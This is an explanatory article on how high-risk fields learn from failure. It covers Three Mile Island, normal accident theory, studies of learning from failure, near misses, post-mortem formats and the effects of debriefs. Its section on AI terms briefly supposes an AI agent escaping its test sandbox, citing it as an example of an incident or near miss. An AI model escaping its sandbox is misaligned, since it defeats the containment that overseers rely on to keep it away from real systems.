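# Learning from failure in high-risk work: post-mortems, apprenticeship and institutional memory, and their use in AI development

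## High-risk work and the three ways it passes on experience

In high-risk work, an error can kill people or cause very large losses, and the people responsible get few chances to practise for the worst case. The usual examples are flying aircraft, running nuclear reactors, operating on patients, refining oil and launching rockets. People in these fields have spent decades working out how to learn from their failures. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) published reviews of some of their failures in 2025 and 2026, which allow a first comparison with these fields.

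High-risk work can cause severe harm, but it also differs from other work in how tightly the parts of the system are linked. A fault in one place spreads before anyone has understood it. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another. A fault in one stage can then cause a problem in the other that is hard to explain. Trial and error, the way most trades learn, is also mostly impossible. A reactor crew, for example, cannot melt a core to find out what the instruments would show. Karlene Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, describes organisations that avoid learning this way "for fear that the first error will be the last trial".

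Written rules cover much of the gap, but never all of it. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011), in *The gift of failure*, point out that nobody can specify every risk in advance, and that organisations sometimes run equipment outside the conditions its designers had in mind. Having a large number of rules can also do harm. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which investigated what was then the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, found that companies and regulators had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. Relying on operators' judgement instead doesn't solve the problem. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident and have often caused one. The information needed to tell the two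 cases apart usually arrives only afterwards.

High-risk work depends on judgement that comes from experience, but most of the people doing it have never had the experience that matters most. Organisations pass it on in three ways. A post-mortem is a structured review after an event that records what happened, why, and what to change. In an apprenticeship, a newcomer learns judgement by doing real work beside an expert and taking on responsibility step by step. Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, which the expert cannot fully put into words. Institutional memory preserves lessons after the people who learned them have left, through procedures, training courses, equipment designs and records that people still consult. None of these is worth much until it changes what people do. Carroll and Fahlbruch write, "If no one behaves differently, learning has not occurred," and add that new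 behaviour without new understanding does not last.

### Failures, incidents and accidents

A failure, in the narrow sense, occurs when a part, a person or a procedure does not do what it should. An incident is an unwanted event in operation, whether or not it did harm. A near miss is an incident that could have done serious harm but did not. An accident is an incident in which the loss is more than trivial, as defined in *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003). A precursor is an earlier, milder event that shares part of its causal chain with a later accident. Authors use these terms differently. Perrow reserves "accident" for damage that spreads beyond one unit and disrupts the output of the whole system, while Carroll and Fahlbruch call everything from surprises to disasters "events".

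| Case | What happened | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relief valve on a reactor | The valve opens correctly, then does not close | Failure; the leak that follows is an incident | President's Commission |
| Vapour cloud over a Florida suburb | The cloud could have exploded, but it was night and no vehicle came by to ignite it | Near miss | Perrow |
| Space shuttle booster seals before 1986 | Seals failed on nine occasions without the loss of a shuttle | Incidents, and precursors of the Challenger accident | Cooke |
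| Challenger, 1986 | The shuttle exploded just over a minute after launch, killing seven | Accident | Cooke |
| Mars Polar Lander | Software took normal signal noise from the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early | Accident without a failed component | Leveson and colleagues |

The Mars lander accident shows why failure and accident should be distinguished. The lander's legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. The shuttle seals illustrate a different difficulty. Engineers could see at the time that a seal had failed, but a failure can be identified as a precursor only after the later accident, so the people who most need to know this have to act without knowing it.

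### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The best-documented precursor in nuclear power occurred on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with a cushion of steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too high.

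That day the steam generators lost their feed water. The coolant heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. Coolant escaped through it, and the pressure fell so far that water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The crew therefore saw falling pressure, which pointed to a leak, and a rising water level, which pointed to too much water. They had never seen these two readings together in training. They relied on the water level and turned off high-pressure injection, the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant.

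Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved either made that decision or went along with it, because instructors had drilled them never to let the pumps fill the system completely. After about twenty minutes he realised what was happening, and the crew closed a backup valve in the same line. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and suffered no serious consequences.

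Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, both promptly carried out post-mortems. On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that the operators had stopped injection without regard to pressure, and suggested guidelines. Nine days later Walters, another employee, replied that the crew had acted as their training required. He assumed that level and pressure would move in the same direction in any loss of coolant, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

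Stronger warnings came in 1978. In January an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that it was possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core and damaged fuel, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same combination of rising level and falling pressure in a report that reached Babcock & Wilcox in April. The company took nine months to answer. According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed any of this on to the companies that ran the reactors.

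At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, eighteen months after Davis-Besse, the relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, the second unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes. The crew saw the water level rise and cut the injection flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, while coolant went on escaping for over two hours. Perrow later wrote that more than half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the Commission expected no detectable rise in cancer, but it estimated that the accident would cost a billion dollars or more. It concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the crew had left the pumps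 running.

All three ways of passing on experience played some part in this story. There was a written account in several memoranda. A handful of people at Davis-Besse also had the skill, having watched the misleading readings appear and worked out what they meant, but nobody at Three Mile Island trained beside them. The Three Mile Island operators instead had a simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, which could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure. They were competent students, and candidates from the plant scored above the national average in the regulator's licensing examinations.

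Institutional memory did worst. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the company neither told its customers nor stressed the fault in its own courses. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, the reports then took months to reach the training department, and operators got one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. The valve at Three Mile Island had itself stuck a year earlier, and the plant responded by installing the indicator light that misled the crew during the accident.

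The engineers who analyzed Davis-Besse understood the danger, but the lesson was lost before it became instructions for the operators who would face that danger. The President's Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety questions but nobody was obliged to settle them.

Derivan places the loss earlier. He argues that the manufacturer never understood how the reactor would behave with a leak at the top of the pressuriser, so it had no correct lesson to pass on, and that the investigators blamed the operators for doing as they were told. Walters's reply partly supports him. But the company had a warning from its own senior engineer by early 1978 and the Tennessee Valley analysis by April, so it had the knowledge by then, even if the people responsible for training did not share it. Derivan also overstates his disagreement with the Commission, which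 named deficient training, confusing procedures and ignorance among suppliers and regulators as reasons for the operators' mistake. His suggestion that investigators held back for fear of what else they might uncover is speculation, as he partly admits. His main point is persuasive, because about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness.

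### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow wrote a paper for the Commission on the organisational side of the accident, and took up the case again in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His explanation, which became known as normal accident theory, rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so one disturbance sets off the next before anyone can step in. Because no part is perfect, two or more small failures in a system with both properties will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. Such an accident is "normal" in the sense that it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare. Adding safeguards helps less than one would hope, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

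Perrow's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he distinguishes these system accidents from component failure accidents, which are far more common and are preventable. He counts the explosions of Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor and the toxic gas release at Bhopal in India among the preventable ones. For systems whose worst accident would be catastrophic, he recommends making them simpler and more loosely coupled, shrinking them, or giving some of them up.

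In the mid-1980s, Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead looked for organisations that ought to have had disasters but had not. They chose the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Such places became known as high-reliability organisations, and the researchers recorded several of their habits. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. Managers leave operational choices to people close to the work and step in when they see something about to go wrong, and training never stops. People send critical information through several channels at once (a carrier of the period had twenty kinds of communication device), and on deck one crew member watches what another does.

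Leveson and colleagues find fault with both camps. They argue that commercial aviation is safe and oil refining dangerous, the opposite of what we would expect if complexity and coupling drove accident rates. (They count refining as manufacturing, which Perrow rated low on both.) Engineers choose how tightly to couple a system, so an industry's level of risk is not fixed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept aircraft far apart and divided the sky into sectors that barely interact. This also weakens the high-reliability researchers' case, because some of their model organisations were never as hard to run safely as they appeared. The aircraft carriers they studied were also at peace at the time, and could call off flying in bad weather with little consequence. Studying organisations chosen for their good records cannot show that their habits produced those records,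 a weakness that Roberts concedes in most of the field's work.

The two theories have different implications for learning. If Perrow is right, an organisation can learn to prevent failures it has already had, but the next system accident will come from a new combination of failures. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to near misses with American nuclear weapons, added reasons why organisations fail to learn even the available lessons. As Cooke summarises his reasons, causes are ambiguous, investigations are political, people hide mistakes, and organisations keep secrets from each other. If the high-reliability researchers are right, close attention to small errors and constant training can prevent serious accidents for very long periods, at least where the technology is stable and the staff understand it almost completely.

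There are few direct tests. Cooke reports one by Wolf, who measured the complexity of 36 oil refineries and found that the more complex ones tended to spill hazardous material more often, though complexity did not significantly predict injuries overall. The study did not measure how reliably each refinery was run, and some of the simpler refineries reported no spills and supplied no injury data, so part of the difference may come from how honestly the refineries kept records. Cooke proposes a compromise in which incidents are inevitable in a complex system, but an organisation that reports and acts on them can make the serious ones rarer.

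Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for unavoidable accidents than Perrow claimed. He counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and says they interacted in an unforeseen way. But the damaging interaction had already happened at Davis-Besse, and several people had described it in writing. The President's Commission held that timely attention to the warnings would probably have prevented the accident, but also that a similar accident was "eventually inevitable" given the existing training, procedures and control room. Both can be true, because such an accident was inevitable only in organisations that did not act on what they knew. This explanation is closer to Sagan's argument than to Perrow's original one.

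### Terms from AI development

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring method grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to work on a task over many steps. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and companies often run one before release. Many evaluations take place in a sandbox, a sealed test environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. An agent's escape from its sandbox is an incident, and it is also a near miss if the agent could have done serious harm outside but did not. The transcript is the record of a model's actions and written reasoning during one run. Investigators at Three Mile Island had a comparable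 record only by luck. No regulation required one, but Babcock & Wilcox had fitted a temporary data recorder when the reactor started up, and nobody had removed it.

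## Whether failure teaches more than success

Failure teaches people only if they notice it, search for an explanation, find the true cause, and make a change that lasts. The common saying that failure is the best teacher assumes that all four happen. At Davis-Besse, engineers noticed the failure and found its cause, but nobody changed the operators' instructions.

### Performance after a failure

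One way to test the whole sequence at once is to see whether organisations do better after failing. Rocket launches suit this test because failures are fairly common and hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail in later launches than organisations with none, according to the summary in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from a statistical model of how quickly the benefit of past launches faded, not from tests of what engineers knew.

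Studies of this kind usually predict the outcome of each attempt from separate running totals of past successes and past failures, a method that can show an effect where none exists. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested it on 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. Past failures still appeared to make later failure less likely, and past successes appeared to make it more likely.

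The reason is clearest in the attempts an organisation makes with, say, exactly two past failures. These are a run of successes ending in a failure, because the next failure moves the total to three. The failure in each such run comes when the count of past successes is highest, which makes successes look harmful. But the overall failure rate is constant, so the model can fit the data only by estimating that past failures make another failure less likely. Running totals also drift without settling around an average, which makes ordinary significance tests detect an effect far more often than they should.

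The same researchers later studied liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. The usual method indicated strong learning from patients' deaths, but it indicated about twice as much in random data. The researchers then used a simpler test, checking whether patients did better when the previous patient at that hospital had died within a day of the operation. Across some 111,600 transplants, these patients' own risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, from a base of about 1.1 percent, though with a wide margin of error. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

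This does not refute the launch study, which differs in its details, and the researchers don't claim it does. They looked back over only ten operations, so they would have missed any lesson that took months to change how a hospital worked. A run of deaths could also have a shared cause that nobody had yet fixed. Still, a strong statistical link between past failures and later success is much weaker evidence of learning than it appears.

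### Which failures people notice

How much people learn from a failure seems to depend on how bad it was. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) covers 20,864 American coal mines and their 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. His university summarised the results in BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85 percent for two years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent, for one year. A death at one mine made a fatal accident at any other American mine 2.5 to 3 percent less likely.

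The 85 percent figure probably rests on few events. Madsen notes that an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, the 938 accidents would have been followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years, even if nobody had learned anything. The true number is probably higher, because large mines have more accidents than the average one, but the estimate still depends on very rare events.

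Organisations often do not investigate smaller failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes a detailed study of nursing by Tucker and Edmondson, which found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. This is unfortunate, because organisations could study minor failures most often and at the lowest cost.

### Other people's failures

It also matters whose failure it was. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 operations over ten years as they learned a new kind of bypass surgery, performed while the heart is still beating. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and allowed for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

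A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in a surgeon's own past successes was associated with a 46 percent improvement in outcomes, while the same rise in the surgeon's own failures was associated with a 76 percent decline. Failures by colleagues at the same hospital were associated with a 37.5 percent improvement, although this result met only a loose standard of statistical significance. Failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect.

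KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which holds that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their actions. A surgeon who blames a death on bad luck has no reason to change anything, while a colleague may see a mistake to avoid. The data cannot show what the surgeons were thinking. The flaw in the usual method can't explain the result for surgeons' own records, because it would have made their failures look helpful. Declining skill, or patients becoming sicker in ways the records missed, could also produce the same pattern. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and the recorded risks of later patients, which rules out part of that explanation.

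The study also found that surgeons benefited more from their own failures once they had many successes behind them, or when more of their colleagues had failed too. It may help explain why research on organisations finds more benefit from failure than research on individuals does. A hospital can still improve if other surgeons learn from a death, even when the one who operated does not.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people learn less from failure than from success. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants in all. Participants answered questions that each had two possible answers, and the experimenters told them whether they were right or wrong, which revealed the correct answer in either case. On a later test, people who had been wrong remembered less than people who had been right. One group consisted of more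 than 300 telemarketers, who answered ten questions about customer service (Eskreis-Winkler, *Oops!*). The proposed explanation is that failure hurts people's self-image, so they stop paying attention. Consistent with this, participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

Later experiments support the basic finding but leave its interpretation uncertain. In *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found that the disadvantage of failure feedback shrank when the feedback spelled out the correct answer. *Learning from failure* (2024) reproduced the harm from failure feedback in three of its six experiments, which had 1,306 participants in total.

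*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* raises a more serious objection to how one of the main tasks was scored. Suppose six people in ten learn from the feedback, while the other four ignore it and stay consistent with their first answer. If that answer was right, all ten score correctly, but if it was wrong, only six do. Failure then seems to teach less, even though the same number of people learned in both cases. Repeating the experiment with the same scoring would reproduce this result without settling what causes it. The data on surgeons are better evidence that people learn little from their own failures, because patient deaths do not depend on how a test is scored.

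### Finding the true cause

Investigators can also stop looking for causes too early. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of American aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006. Investigators attributed 96 percent of the accidents largely to the flight crew, and in 81 percent they reported people as the only cause. Other investigations find very little. NASA slides on orbital launches from 1989 to 2017 count 142 failures in 2,309 attempts, and list the failed system as unknown in a fifth of the failures.

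Some failures prompt a better search than others. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured how varied each airline's causes were with the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes of different kinds scores 1.39. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score lower than a mechanical fault, a maintenance error and a pilot error, although both have three causes.

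Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. The average rate was about 4 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events with a rate 1.66 lower. Repeated events with the same kind of cause did not make that cause rarer, except where it had been the only cause of each event.

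An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety among failures could help. A pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and it crashed or was damaged. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to put covers back on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Either event alone could have ended with someone taking the blame, but the two together led the airline to look for what the pilot and the mechanics had in common, and it found that everyone was under pressure to leave on time.

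The statistics are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Airlines whose accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer pilot errors. This could mean that managers had stopped blaming pilots and fixed the underlying problems, or that the pilots themselves had learned more. The largest airlines did not show this benefit and seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience instead. Haunschild and Sullivan counted events over the previous three years instead of an airline's lifetime, which avoids part of the problem with running totals.

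Their results also complicate the idea that worse failures teach more, which *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* (Liu and Triantis) describes as a clear pattern across airlines, mines and rocket launches. Among all the airlines they studied, more severe accidents were followed by higher accident rates. More severe accidents were followed by lower rates only among airlines that flew few types of aircraft. People may pay close attention to a severe accident and still misunderstand why it happened.

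### How long the lesson lasts

In the coal mines, the safety benefit of a fatal accident began to fade after two years and was gone after about five. Madsen told BYU News that he was surprised to find a mine just as unsafe by then as it had been before the accident. The launch study suggests that organisations forget more slowly. If they lose 11 percent of what they learned from a failure each year, they still have a little over half of it after five years.

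Staff turnover may account for some of the difference. Madsen points out that 37 percent of mining employees leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people at a mine during the accident would still be there five years later. The turnover explanation is Madsen's opinion, because his data could not show why the benefit disappeared. At other American mines, the effect of a fatal accident grew stronger after three or four years before it faded. He thinks the likely reason was new regulation, which takes time to introduce but does not depend on anyone remembering the accident.

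### When there are too few failures to count

An organisation that prevents most failures has few to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations learn more from a rare event by having many people examine it, from different points of view and in more detail than its outcome alone would justify. Organisations can also study near misses, or imagine events that might have happened. But a group can settle on an account that everyone finds convincing and that is still wrong, since a single accident gives them little to test it against.

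A long record of success is less reassuring than it feels, and it is possible to calculate by how much. Suppose that every flight has the same chance of failure, p, and that one flight's outcome does not affect the next. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5 percent:

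(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger was destroyed in January 1986. That record was compatible with any failure rate from close to zero to nearly 12 percent, or about one flight in nine, so it did not show how safe the shuttle was. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the failure rate within NASA ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. A flight record could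 have supported the engineers' figure only after some 300 flights without a loss, and the managers' only after 300,000.

The shuttle flew 135 times in all, with two losses, a rate of about 1.5 percent. At that rate, 24 successes in a row would happen about 70 percent of the time. NASA had not been especially lucky before 1986, and its record was too short to show whether the shuttle was fairly dangerous or very safe.

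### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give an organisation more to study. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had had no accidents from which to estimate an accident rate, but nine failures of its booster seals were enough to show that the fault was frequent and to compare the conditions in which it occurred.

The nine seal failures had all ended safely, but they could not show how often a failed seal would destroy a shuttle. Nine safe outcomes are compatible with a 28 percent chance of disaster each time. Someone who counted them as nine successes would have concluded that the shuttle could tolerate a failed seal. March, Sproull and Tamuz saw the same ambiguity in aviation, where a pilot avoiding a collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it.

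People often treat a near-miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager in charge of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission failed, succeeded, or succeeded only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although they had the same information about the odds as the other participants.

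NASA made a similar mistake in 2002. The shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch, but the agency investigated very little because the mission succeeded, according to strategy+business. The following year, foam came off Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

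## How a post-mortem is run and how much it helps

Most post-mortems are far smaller than the Columbia investigation, and some take only a few minutes. Armies, hospitals, software companies and aviation authorities have each developed their own form.

### The after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review, a short post-mortem that the people who did the work hold soon afterwards, whether the work went well or badly. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) divides it into four parts. The facilitator, a unit leader or an outside observer, first restates what was supposed to happen. The participants then establish what did happen, often in time order and from as many points of view as possible. In a formal review, the commander of the exercise's opposing force also explains the enemy's plan. Next, the participants discuss what went right and wrong,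 measured against the Army's written standard for the task. Finally, they decide what to do differently and who is responsible for each change. The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports*, written for chaplains, adds "why did it occur?" as a separate question.

The 2013 guide gives the example of a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post. The squad leader lays out pinecones to represent the soldiers, and the squad talks through the fight before training continues. Leaders plan formal reviews six to eight weeks before the exercise and allow 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, or about two hours for a battalion. Everyone in a squad or platoon attends, while larger units may send only their leaders.

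Several rules encourage people to talk. The facilitator asks open questions, refers to "the platoon leader" instead of naming the lieutenant, and leaves at the end so that the soldiers can talk in private. The unit then retrains on whatever it did badly and rewrites its standing procedures if they caused the problem. *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces new U.S. Army guidance with a chapter on follow-up, including how to record lessons for other units. The Army's Quick-Fire system sends observations from exercises and operations to the offices that turn them into finished lessons.

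### The morbidity and mortality conference

Hospital departments hold morbidity and mortality conferences, usually weekly or monthly, to discuss patients who died or suffered complications. A doctor who treated the patient, often a trainee, presents the case from the first symptoms to the outcome. Colleagues ask what the team knew at each point and what else it could have done, and senior doctors draw out the lessons. In better-organised conferences, someone also takes responsibility for changing a procedure or piece of equipment and reports back at a later meeting.

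The conference is partly a way of teaching doctors, so nurses, pharmacists and managers are often absent, although they may know more about why a test result arrived late. Discussions are usually confidential, and American state laws generally keep them out of malpractice trials, so other hospitals rarely hear what a department has learned. This may be one reason the heart surgeons in Massachusetts seemed to learn nothing from failures at other hospitals.

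Hospitals also use a method closer to the Army's. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a debrief in which the team reviews its own work with a checklist and sets goals for improvement.

### The software post-mortem

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its services running, write a post-mortem after any significant unwanted event. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of their handbook, lists common triggers: disruption to users above a set threshold, any loss of data, an engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, or a fault that the monitoring missed. Teams agree on the criteria beforehand.

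The post-mortem document describes the impact, the recovery, the causes and the actions to take. Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016), in *Site Reliability Engineering*, give an invented example in which a Shakespeare search service fails for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. They list two contributing factors, meaning conditions that made the failure possible or more likely without being its only cause. These were exceptionally heavy traffic and a software fault that used up resources whenever a search failed. Senior engineers review each draft and check, among other things, whether the analysis went deep enough. The team then shares the document widely within the company and adds it to a collection of past incidents.

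A second Google chapter titled *Postmortem Culture* works through a real outage. Google was retiring a rack of servers, which involves erasing their disks. The automated process erased them but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no restriction. Within minutes it had wiped every server of that type worldwide. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, and few users noticed anything during the two days it took to reinstall the machines.

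The engineers circulated their post-mortem within a week of closing the incident. Every action had an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a checkable result, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines had gone out of service. The chapter contrasts this with a deliberately bad version, which came out after four months, went only to the team and listed only one preventive action, to "make humans less error-prone".

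Three years later, a similar incident took some of these servers out of service again. Google says the earlier actions greatly reduced the damage, but this is a single case chosen by the company. Google also credits post-mortems with reducing its outages overall, though it gives no figures.

### The air-accident investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement on civil aviation, sets the procedure for investigating air accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the aviation regulator, leads investigations.

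After an air accident, investigators secure the wreckage and the flight recorders, interview witnesses, and split into groups on subjects such as engines, weather and crew performance. The NTSB lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions contribute technical experts, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. A preliminary report of the facts is due within 30 days. The investigators then analyse the evidence and send a draft to the other countries involved for comment. They aim to publish the final report within a year, though complex cases often take longer. The final report includes safety recommendations, each addressed to an organisation that could act on it.

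Investigators cannot force anyone to follow these recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days but may reject it. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and whether it considers the response acceptable. The deadline and publication make it much harder to leave a warning unanswered, which partly remedies the failure to resolve warnings before Three Mile Island.

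| Form | Who takes part | How soon | Who sees the result | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-action review | Everyone in a small unit, leaders in a large one | During the exercise or just after | The unit, sometimes the wider Army | The unit |
| Morbidity and mortality conference | Mostly doctors from one department | At a regular weekly or monthly meeting | The department, in confidence | Often nobody in particular |
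| Google's post-mortem | Engineers involved, with senior reviewers | Within about a week, in the good example | The company, sometimes customers | The owner of each action |
| Air-accident investigation | Official investigators, with outside experts | Starts at once, often lasts over a year | The public | Recipients must reply but can refuse |

People who review their own work can act on what they learn within minutes, but they can change only what they control. A squad can change how it moves, for example, but it can't redesign its radios. Air-accident investigators can put pressure on a manufacturer or a regulator, but other crews may fly the same type of aircraft for a year before the final report comes out. Investigators can make urgent recommendations sooner.

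### Audits, disciplinary inquiries and pre-mortems

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, define a debrief, or after-action review, by four features: participants work things out for themselves, they aim to improve rather than judge, they discuss specific events, and they draw on more than one source of information. An air-accident investigation lacks the first feature, since outsiders do most of the work, but it has the other three.

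An audit checks whether an organisation meets a standard, and can happen without an incident. A disciplinary inquiry decides whether someone broke a rule and what the penalty should be. People who fear a penalty have good reason to say little, so organisations usually try to keep such inquiries separate from post-mortems.

A pre-mortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, takes place before the work starts. Once a team has a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have a full list, and the team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everyone has to explain a failure, people with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal.

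There is little evidence on how well pre-mortems work. In an experiment that Klein drew on, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible, but the reasons were not necessarily better. Klein and colleagues later asked students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who ran a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons. Neither experiment tested whether pre-mortems make real projects fail less often.

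A pre-mortem is also limited to failures the team can imagine. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google is adopting methods from safety engineering to anticipate incidents, including major outages in which no single component fails.

### How much reviews improve performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 31 studies, which covered 46 separate samples and 2,136 people or teams. They expressed each result as an effect size, written d:

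d = (average score with reviews − average score without reviews) / standard deviation of the scores

The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team that held reviews scored higher than about 75 percent of those that did not. With one picked at random from each group, the one that held reviews would do better about 68 percent of the time.

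Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25 percent improvement in performance. Their percentages match the rise in percentile rank, here from the 50th to the 75th, and scores may rise by much less. Suppose teams without reviews average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of 0.67 would raise the average to 76.7 points, an increase of just under 10 percent.

| Samples included | Number of samples | Effect size | Share of unreviewed group below the average reviewed member |
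|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Without three extreme results | 43 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 76% |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 71% |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 60% |

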